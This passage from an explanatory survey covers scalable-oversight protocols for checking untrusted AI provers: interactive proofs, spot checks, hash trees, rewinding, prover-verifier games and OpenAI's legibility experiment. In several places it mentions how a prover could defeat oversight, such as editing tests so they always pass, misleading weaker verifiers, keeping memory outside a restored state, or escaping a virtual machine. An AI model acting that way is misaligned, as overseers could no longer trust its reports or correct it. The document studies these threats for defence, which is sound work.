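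The later results support Barnes on the theory. The October 2026 protocol covers the same class of arguments, and the lower bound implies that no protocol can cover much more. The practical question is how often true answers have arguments that tolerate small errors. Barnes thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She cites translation learned without paired examples as a case where there is probably no compact and stable argument.

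She would prefer a protocol that can identify when debaters would know where any flaw was. A mathematician may see at once that a proposed lemma is false, even though a full proof has thousands of steps that all have to hold. Such a proof has a high ρ in theory, but Bob wouldn't have to search it at random.

Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having models debate whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. Irving wants more experiments with human participants and more datasets built to expose obfuscation, because he thinks most studies since 2020 have been too small to detect it.

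## Checking a single untrusted prover

Most forms of debate depend on a second strong system that objects when the first one lies. *How to Avoid Debate* notes that this requires the two models to have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one to argue for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether to trust any model.

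An older theorem suggests that the second debater is unnecessary. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The proof replaces logic with arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The three brackets from the debate example, (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z), then become the polynomial

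P(x, y, z) = [1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)] × [1 − (1 − y)(1 − z)] × (1 − yz)

When the variables are 0 or 1, P is 1 if all three brackets are true and 0 otherwise. But P also has a value at points such as x = 40, where the formula has no truth value, and the judge uses these extra values to catch lies.

Suppose the prover correctly claims that exactly three of the eight combinations of values make the formula true. The eight values of P should then add up to 3. To keep the numbers small, both sides work modulo 101, which means they use only the remainder after dividing by 101.

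1. The prover leaves x open, adds up P over the four combinations of y and z, and reports the result, x + 1. The judge checks that x = 0 and x = 1 together give 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and sets x to it. The prover now has to show that the four remaining values add up to 41.
3. The prover leaves y open, adds up P over z, and reports 40 − 39y. The judge checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 40 + 1 = 41, and sets y to a random number, say 7. The new total is −233, which is 70 modulo 101.
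4. The prover reports 70(7 − 6z)(1 − 7z). Setting z = 0 and z = 1 gives 490 − 420 = 70, as it should. The judge sets z to 3, which gives 48.
5. The judge puts x = 40, y = 7 and z = 3 into P, without the prover's help, and gets 48 as well.

Now suppose the prover claims there are four such combinations. In the first step it can't report x + 1, because that gives 3. It might report 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The lines x + 1 and 2x + 1 meet only at x = 0, so unless the judge happens to pick 0, the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. This repeats every round until the judge calculates the last value and finds the mistake. In general, two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points. The degrees in x, y and z are 1, 3 and 2, so the judge misses a lie with probability at most 6/101. With a prime close to 2⁶¹ instead of 101, the probability is below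 3 in 10¹⁸.

A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds, although it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. To handle the quantified formulas of PSPACE, the protocol takes the values with a variable set to 0 and to 1, then multiplies them if the quantifier is "for every" and combines them like an "or" if it is "there is". Both operations raise the polynomial's degree, so the full protocol adds rounds to lower it.

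### Why human judgement breaks the proof

In the last step, the judge has to calculate P at a random point. Suppose one of the brackets is a human judgement of whether people would trust a study, given whether it was randomised (x), had a control group (y) and was registered in advance (z). People can answer this for any of the eight real combinations, but not for x = 40, y = 7 and z = 3, because no such study exists.

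There is a polynomial that has degree one in each variable and matches people's answers on the eight real combinations. But to calculate its value at the random point, the judge would generally need all eight answers. If the description of a study has 100 yes-or-no features, that number rises to 2¹⁰⁰. An unlimited prover could calculate the value, but the judge couldn't check it.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult an arbitrary oracle. The debate theorem relativises because the debaters choose ordinary values and the judge only asks the oracle an ordinary question. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Guan and colleagues note that its proof works again if the judge can also query a polynomial extension of the oracle, but nobody has such an extension of human judgement.

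UK AISI proposes the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs is useful for AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle. Human judgement is treated as an oracle because we can question people but can't write their judgement down as a formula. A result that relativises may still not be useful, and the heuristic doesn't apply to protocols for tasks that don't involve human judgement.

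Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover protocol can relativise for every computation. *How to Avoid Debate* illustrates this with a computation that queries a random oracle many times and whose output depends on every answer. If the output is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, one false answer reverses it. A judge who checks 1,000 of a million answers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 990,000 for a 99% chance. According to Guan and colleagues, such results hold even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

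A second debater helps because a single prover has no reason to point out its own lie. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob goes through the same million answers and names the false one, so the judge asks only one question.

### Spot checks for robust computations

*How to Avoid Debate*, which Chen, Kalai and Xi presented at ICML in 2026, gets around the impossibility result by restricting the computations. One restriction is ε-robustness, which means that a computation's output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. This is stricter than the related stability condition that the later debate protocols require.

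Suppose a research review involves 10,000 human judgements and its conclusion would survive 500 mistakes, so ε is 5%. The prover predicts all 10,000 judgements and reports a conclusion. If the conclusion is false, more than 500 of the predictions must be wrong. The judge picks q of them at random and asks people the same questions. The chance that all q are right is at most

(1 − ε)^q = 0.95^q

With q = 90 samples, the judge has a 0.0099 probability of missing the lie, so it catches the lie with 99% probability. The number of samples needed is the same for a review of any length, even one with 10 million judgements, but it rises as ε falls. The judge needs 459 samples if a lie requires 1% false answers, and 4,603 if it requires 0.1%.

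The theorems assume the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If people's answers vary, the judge has to allow a few mismatches and take more samples, as in the two-ball test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. As with stable arguments, this doesn't help against a prover that puts all its lies under one step. In a chain of 1,000 judgements with 99 people answering each, the prover needs only 50 false answers to change one majority. These are 0.05% of all the answers, so the judge needs about 9,100 samples, while checking every link in the original chain takes 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define the tasks that redundancy makes robust, and which realistic tasks are already robust.

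Robustness is a stronger condition than it may seem when later questions depend on earlier answers. If a person wrongly excludes a study, the later questions in the review may be about entirely different studies. The definition counts this as one error, provided that the later answers are correct for the questions actually asked. The output must still be the same despite all the changes that follow from the error.

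### From spot checks to a proof

Random sampling fails if the prover can wait to see which 90 answers the judge will check, make those correct, and lie about the rest. The judge also has to know that the answers lead to the stated conclusion, and that the questions are the ones the instructions call for. If the record is very long, the judge can't check this by reading it.

The first protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads a few entries of a long record and rejects it, with high probability, if it is far from every acceptable record. A record is acceptable if its answers lead to the prover's conclusion. If the conclusion is false, robustness guarantees that the true record is far from acceptable. The judge asks the prover for a few entries, puts the corresponding questions to the oracle, and runs a second interactive proof to confirm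 that they are the right questions. An entry that passes both tests must match the true record, so the prover can't invent entries to suit the judge's choice.

This works if all the questions are known at the start. If some depend on earlier answers, the second proof would itself involve human judgement, so the judge can't run it in the same way. To fix this, the prover sends a checksum, a short summary of the record, for each level of questions. Two different records that are both close to the correct one always have different checksums, so once the prover has sent a checksum, only one such record matches it.

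A third version uses a hash tree. The prover applies a hash function to each entry, then to pairs of the resulting codes, and so on until one short code is left. The prover sends this code before the judge picks any samples. To reveal one entry from a list of a million, the prover sends the entry and about 20 intermediate codes, and the judge recomputes the final code. A separate protocol shows that the list behind the code leads to the conclusion. With ε = 5%, the judge checks 40 random entries per run and fails to pick any false ones at most 13.5% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this figure.

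The fourth version drops robustness and assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, which the judge can question at any point. The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all its questions and another, F, that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point u, asks the oracle the single question G(u), and checks that the reply equals F(u). With a million questions, an oracle of degree 20 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false F passes this test with probability at most about 6 × 10⁻³². Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, so the method could in principle verify a computation that consults a copy of the web. Chen and colleagues see the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

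The table omits logarithmic factors. The length of the input is n, the number of oracle questions in the full computation is ℓ, the length of its longest chain of steps is D, and the number of levels of questions is d. The first two versions accept a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Version | Judge's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known at the start | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D | Any prover |
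| Robust, questions may depend on answers | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD | Any prover |
| Robust, with a hash tree | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | n | 1 | Nearly constant | Polynomial-time provers |

The term εℓD can be large. With a million questions, 100 steps in the longest chain and ε = 5%, it is 5 million, so the protocol saves human answers but not computer time. A computation that tolerates 5% false answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the judge can set ε to 0.01% instead. The term then falls to 10,000, but 1/ε rises from 20 to 10,000. People's time usually costs far more than a computer's, so ε = 5% is better when the oracle is a person.

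### Soundness that depends on cryptography

The first two versions have statistical soundness, which means they are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The last two have only computational soundness, so a prover that could solve certain hard problems could cheat. They require much less work from the judge, but they assume a limit on what the untrusted system can compute, which is awkward when the capability gap is large.

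The hash-tree version assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash code. A prover that could do this might prepare true and false versions of an entry that both fit the same final code. If the judge sampled that entry, the prover would show the true version.

The low-degree version also relies on the short integer solution (SIS) problem. Given a list of vectors, the problem is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, so that multiplying each vector by its number and adding the results gives zero modulo some number. SIS is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A variant called Module-SIS uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the calculations faster but which an attacker might exploit.

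Cryptographers trust such assumptions because experts have tried to break them for years and failed. AI made that evidence less convincing in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. HAWK's security depends on a problem about structured lattices, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains.

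In October, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-found results that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving logical formulas with n variables takes, in the worst case, at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. Other researchers then used the results to find a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which much of today's internet security depends. A subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow to run, so this does not by itself break any system. Guan and colleagues cite these results as a reason to question whether oversight should rely on cryptographic assumptions at all.

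Anthropic's next results concerned lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, assessed them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (30 November 2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices whose running time grows like n^(log n), only slightly faster than a polynomial. For the smallest versions of the current US standards, it would still need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. For an oversight protocol, this favours the unstructured form of SIS over Module-SIS, although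 the unstructured form is slower.

Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, prompted warnings from US agencies in early December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

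No published result breaks the hash functions used in a hash tree, but an unpublished one might. An oversight protocol has one advantage over encryption, because someone can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it in ten years, while a prover has to break the hash function as the protocol runs. But the prover is an AI system that may be better at cryptography than anyone else, and it could use an attack without publishing it first.

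### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography by using control of the prover's computer, which judges in the classical theorems don't have. A developer can save the complete state of an AI model, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first question. They call a protocol that uses this a rewindable interactive proof.

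Rewinding fixes the prover's possible answers in a single record, as the hash tree does. If the judge asks for entry 17, restores the prover's earlier state and asks for entry 4,000, the second answer can't depend on the first question. The answers of a debater's copies are fixed in the same way in Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination, but with rewinding the judge chooses the questions.

The protocol for robust computations works as follows:

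1. The prover carries out the computation and encodes the full record, including every answer it attributes to the oracle, with an error-correcting code. Any two different records then have encodings that differ in many places. The prover keeps the encoded record instead of sending it.
2. The judge reads a few symbols of it, rewinding before each one, and checks that it is close to the encoding of a valid run that ends in the claimed output.
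3. The judge picks oracle questions at random, recovers them and their recorded answers with the prover's help, and puts the same questions to the real oracle.
4. The judge accepts if every check succeeds.

With ε = 5%, the third step takes 36 questions. One run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, because the first two kinds of check contribute at most 1/12 each and the random sample at most 1/6. Twenty-six runs reduce this probability to below one in a trillion. These bounds hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, so advances in cryptography cannot affect them.

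The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation. The judge has to read the description of the computation once, because changing a single step could change the output. After that, the judge's time for each new input depends only on the input length, the output length and 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

Two provers who can't communicate could replace one prover whom the judge rewinds, but the standard conversion weakens the guarantee considerably. If the judge asks 100 questions and the original protocol accepts a false claim at most 1/3 of the time, the two-prover version is only guaranteed to accept one at most 99.3% of the time. It would take about 165 repetitions to bring that bound back down to 1/3.

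### The experiment with digits

Guan and colleagues tested what resources the protocol requires, using the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a small neural network that, like the judge in that experiment, tries to recognise a digit from six pixels. For each image they fixed many random sets of six pixels, and the computation determined whether the network chose a given digit for more than half of them. The prover had to convince the judge of the result.

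The experiments used 50 images and between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ oracle questions, with the allowed error set at about one in a trillion. The table gives medians, with the judge's and prover's times calculated from the reported ratios. Direct evaluation means looking up every answer and counting the votes.

| Oracle questions in the computation | Questions the judge asks | Direct evaluation | Judge's time | Prover's time |
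|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 227 ms |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 912 ms |

The judge asks about 76 questions at every computation size because the majorities were large. The prover usually had to falsify about 31% of the answers to reverse the result, and sampling about 76 answers reduces the chance of missing every false one to one in two trillion. For the largest computations, direct evaluation needs about 840,000 times as many questions. The judge becomes faster than direct evaluation when direct evaluation needs about 7 million questions. In this experiment, the oracle's answers were stored in a table and took almost no time to look up. If each answer required a person or a large model, the protocol would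 save time on much smaller computations.

The test conditions were favourable. The researchers chose images whose smallest version tolerated at least 12.5% false answers, and every prover was honest, so the experiment measured the resources the protocol used, not how often the judge catches a liar. They also note that the judge could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many selections. The protocol is needed when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

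A second experiment compared rewinding with cryptography on computing many hash codes, a task without an oracle. It replaced the hash tree in Flock, an existing proof system, with rewinding. This made the prover about 1.8 to 2.1 times faster and cut its time on the largest task from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a lower security requirement. A prover in Flock can retry in private until it finds a false proof that passes, but a prover that the judge rewinds gets only one attempt per run. The judge can therefore accept a chance of error around one in a trillion, which would be too high for Flock.

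### What rewinding requires

A prover must not keep any memory outside the state that the judge restores. If it can write "the judge asked for entry 17" in a file that survives the restoration, it can adapt its later answers, and the guarantee fails. An AI agent could do the same by sending messages to another copy of itself or storing data on a website. The saved state must also include the prover's source of random numbers. With access to a clock, the prover could also tell early questions from late ones and answer them differently.

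This replaces an assumption about mathematics with one about computer security. Guan and colleagues suggest trusted hardware or a virtual machine whose complete state the judge can save. A prover that can break out of the virtual machine could defeat the protocol without solving any hard mathematical problem. Their estimates of the resources required also leave out saving and restoring. The judge restores the prover before every question, and with a large model, each restoration means copying its state.

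Like doubly-efficient debate, all of these protocols need someone to write a description of the computation that the prover is supposed to carry out, though the judge may be too weak to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single-prover protocol could work for tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

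## Training provers and verifiers against each other

An interactive proof specifies a rule for the judge and a strategy for an honest prover. A trained model may not have learned that strategy, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule. Researchers have therefore tried training the prover, the judge (usually called the verifier in this work), or both.

### Why the verifier should commit first

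In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together. They rewarded the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to say "yes", even when the correct answer was "no". The networks therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

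In one task, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contains a single plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the grid, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sends the position of the blue plus if there is one. If there isn't, the prover sends the position of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects that patch.

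Whether the game leads to a reliable check depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the plus is blue in half of the grids and red in the other half, and the prover commits first. If the prover always points to the plus, the verifier can learn to say "yes" with 99% probability when it is blue and 1% when it is red. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of "yes", which averages about 2.3. If the prover instead sends the same useless message every time, the verifier can do no better than say "yes" with 50% probability, and the penalty falls to 0.69, so the prover does best by giving no information.

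If the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule "accept only if the patch shows a blue plus". The prover's best reply is to point to the plus when it is blue, and no message will make the verifier accept when it is red. The verifier must also commit before it sees the grid, or it could choose "yes" or "no" for that grid without learning to check anything.

| Order | Does every equilibrium give a complete and sound check? | What can go wrong |
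|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | No | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then they see the question | No | The prover sends useless messages |
| Verifier sees the question before committing | No | The verifier picks a fixed answer |

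Anil and colleagues used the simultaneous version in their experiments because its equilibria are easier to compute. They then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier rejected every false claim, and still rejected 99% of them when the researchers optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with an always-cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The researchers note that the frozen verifier might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

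### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains only the prover. A person writes the verifier and proves that it is sound, so training affects only how often the model can prove its correct answers.

They tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof is a pair of multipliers, 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that

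4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. A model that claimed the answer was 9 would need integer multipliers that give 9, but every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18, so the soundness error is zero.

The model was a small transformer (6.3 million parameters), the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained it on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

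| What the model learned from | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own proofs and learns only from those the verifier accepts, so it must already succeed some of the time. This stage took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for learning from proofs with intermediate steps. Those steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the multipliers by repeated division.

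With the model in the second row, a user who accepts only proved answers would discard about 39% of the right ones but would never accept a wrong one. Soundness holds for every pair of numbers, while the 60.3% is an average over pairs drawn from a particular distribution. The title of the 2025 conference version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, refers to this difference. In general, if the verifier accepts a share β of a model's answers and has soundness error s, at least a share β − s of the answers are right.

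Each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. *How to Avoid Debate* also points out that the method applies only to computations that already have interactive proofs.

Amit and colleagues consider reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, an implementation of their method. But the verifier in this training is often a set of software tests that nobody has proved sound. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, AI systems often find ways to cheat when the training set-up is even slightly wrong, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

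### A trained verifier

Nobody has a sound verifier for checking whether a program does what a plain-English description asks. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) therefore train the verifier as well, using examples with known answers.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* shows that the result for verifiers that commit first holds only when the two networks' strategies are restricted. Letting the prover send only one message also limits the game to problems in NP. In the paper's version of the game, the prover and verifier exchange several messages, and each network's loss depends on the worst case instead of the average. If a problem has a valid interactive proof, a prover and verifier form one exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier committing first.

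The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that equilibrium. A finite set of examples may not include the worst case, so developers need either a problem regular enough for the examples to represent it or an adversary that can search all possible inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day analysed both options but used neither in their experiments.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. For each programming problem, the researchers took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the verifier was about 11% more accurate with a prover than when trained alone. There were also fewer programs that it got wrong in all ten attempts.

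An experiment with small graphs showed why several messages can help. The verifier learned to check almost perfectly whether two graphs were the same apart from the names of their points. A simple way to check this is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which the verifier can't do unless it can send messages.

Hammond and Adam-Day write that nobody should take the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that it trains powerful models to mislead weaker ones, and that this skill might carry over to misleading people.

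### OpenAI's legibility experiment

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to convince a small verifier also makes the model's work easier for people to check. The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers.

The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model itself often got wrong.

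The researchers then set up a game in which one model played two provers, with the prompt telling it whether to be helpful or sneaky. Each round had two stages:

1. A new verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. A new prover learns by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role, it earns the most for right solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

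Both models start afresh in every round, so only the verifier's examples change. The provers and verifiers also train on separate sets of problems.

The results depended on how the reward was designed. In the version that worked best, any solution that the verifier rated below average for its problem received a fixed penalty, even if it was correct. When the reward instead put correctness first and the verifier's rating second, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking for mistakes.

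To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers only to be sneaky. These provers could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of their computing power until round four, counting from zero. When the verifier had a hundredth, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after round zero.

The method worked only for a certain range of capability gaps, measured by the computing power used in each model's initial training:

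| Verifier's computing power relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Helpful provers improve over the rounds, and sneaky ones need longer to succeed |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but poor legibility and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped at the two extremes. But they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

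Over the rounds of training, the contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, people made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as they did judging those from the new method.

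In a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, the contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work, whose errors grew subtler, such as a single phrase translated into the wrong equation. In the same pilot, simpler training without a sneaky role made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a legibility tax. The experiment also needed a known answer for every training problem. The problems were easy enough that the contractors' main constraint was time, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that people couldn't solve even with more time.

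### Separate explanations, and critiques of critiques

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might come from using the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two tasks. One model learns to answer as accurately as possible, then a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. In the experiments, the solutions became easier to follow without loss of accuracy, but the evidence for legibility is qualitative and no study with people has measured it. The original tax may also have arisen because the provers had no chance to reason before writing their solutions.

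A translated solution may not describe how the first model reached its answer. This matters if the aim is to find out what the model was trying to do, rather than only to check the answer.

Proofs are harder to grade than school problems because a flawed proof can end in a true statement, and comparing its last line with a known answer won't reveal the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reports that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used a debate-like method from Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique.

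The second critique can correct a bad incentive. If a critic is rewarded for saying that a flawed proof is flawed, it can earn the reward by inventing an error and overlooking the real one. A second model can check whether the reported error exists and withhold the reward if it doesn't. However, the second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and a third model added to check it would have the same problem. A formal proof avoids this problem because a small program checks every step in place of the last critic.

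### What a trained verifier's record covers

A proof of soundness for a fixed verifier covers even provers that don't exist yet, whereas a trained verifier has only a record against the provers used to train or test it. If 1,000 independent attacks on a trained verifier all fail, we can be 95% confident that another attack of the same kind has less than about a 0.3% chance of success. But a more capable model may find a different kind of attack, and the record puts no bound on that attack's chance of success. This is a serious weakness when the capability gap is expected to grow.

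Learning theory can sometimes replace a measured error rate with a proven one, but such bounds are usually averages too. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) bounds how often a trained verifier rejects correct proofs. If the learner chooses from a finite set H of possible verifiers and has m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error is at most proportional to

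(|H| + log(1/δ))/m

where |H| is the number of possible verifiers. The bound applies to correct proofs drawn from a given distribution, not to each proof separately. It is also useless for neural networks of ordinary size. Even a network with only a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, far more than any number of examples.

### Counting only checks with a known error rate

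People who use AI systems also act as verifiers, but without a proof of soundness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a way to let a person ask a model anything and still have a soundness guarantee. Only checks with a bounded chance of passing a false claim count towards acceptance.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything this requires, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, a correctly performed check passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J, whatever the model says. If the organiser performs each check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

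q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim and the review ends. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the agreed number of rounds runs out first.

If the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so on average it never rises. Because the score starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With δ = 5%, the organiser accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if the model adapts its answers to the earlier questions. A true claim can still fail, because the model may give a poor answer or the organiser may make a mistake. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product, over all the rounds needed, of the chances that the model answers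 well and the organiser makes no mistake.

The guarantee can be impractical. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and the score needs 332 passed checks to reach 20. Even if the model always answers well, the theorem guarantees only a 0.9³³² chance of accepting a true schedule, which is less than one in a quadrillion. The real chance may be much higher, since not every human mistake leads to a rejection.

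A well-designed check can accept fewer wrong answers than redoing the work with the same effort. To check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. A wrong product passes each check with probability at most 1/2. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Doing the full multiplication with the same total effort gives 6.2% and 93.8%, which misses a 5% target for false acceptance. The comparison depends on the assumed difficulty of each task, and halving that of the full multiplication brings it within the target too.

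Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second model played the verifier and used its own judgement instead of checks with known error rates. The prover was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

| Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
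|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder questions) | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) |

The verifier did well on the first set but not on the second, although the prover was the same. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier accepted 73.5% of right answers and 36.9% of wrong ones on the harder questions. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference between these two rates may be due to chance, and a different deceptive strategy might succeed more often.

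No people took part in the simulations, so nobody has yet measured c for this protocol. The theorem requires c to hold in every round and against every model, so an average success rate would not be enough. For example, a deceptive model could make the organiser more likely to make a mistake by presenting accurate records in a confusing order.

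## Formal proofs and machine proof checkers

A person who checks an AI system's work can misread a record or lose track of a long argument. With a formal proof, a program does the checking instead. The prover writes the whole argument in a language with exact rules, and a small trusted program called the proof kernel checks whether each step follows those rules. The AI laboratories mostly used the language Lean for the proofs they published in 2026.

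### A small proof, step by step

A short example, adapted from the article *Lean (proof assistant)*, proves that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap_parts (p : Prop) (q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem for any two statements p and q, and the second line proves it. Lean treats proofs as data. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p followed by a proof of q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks the second line like this:

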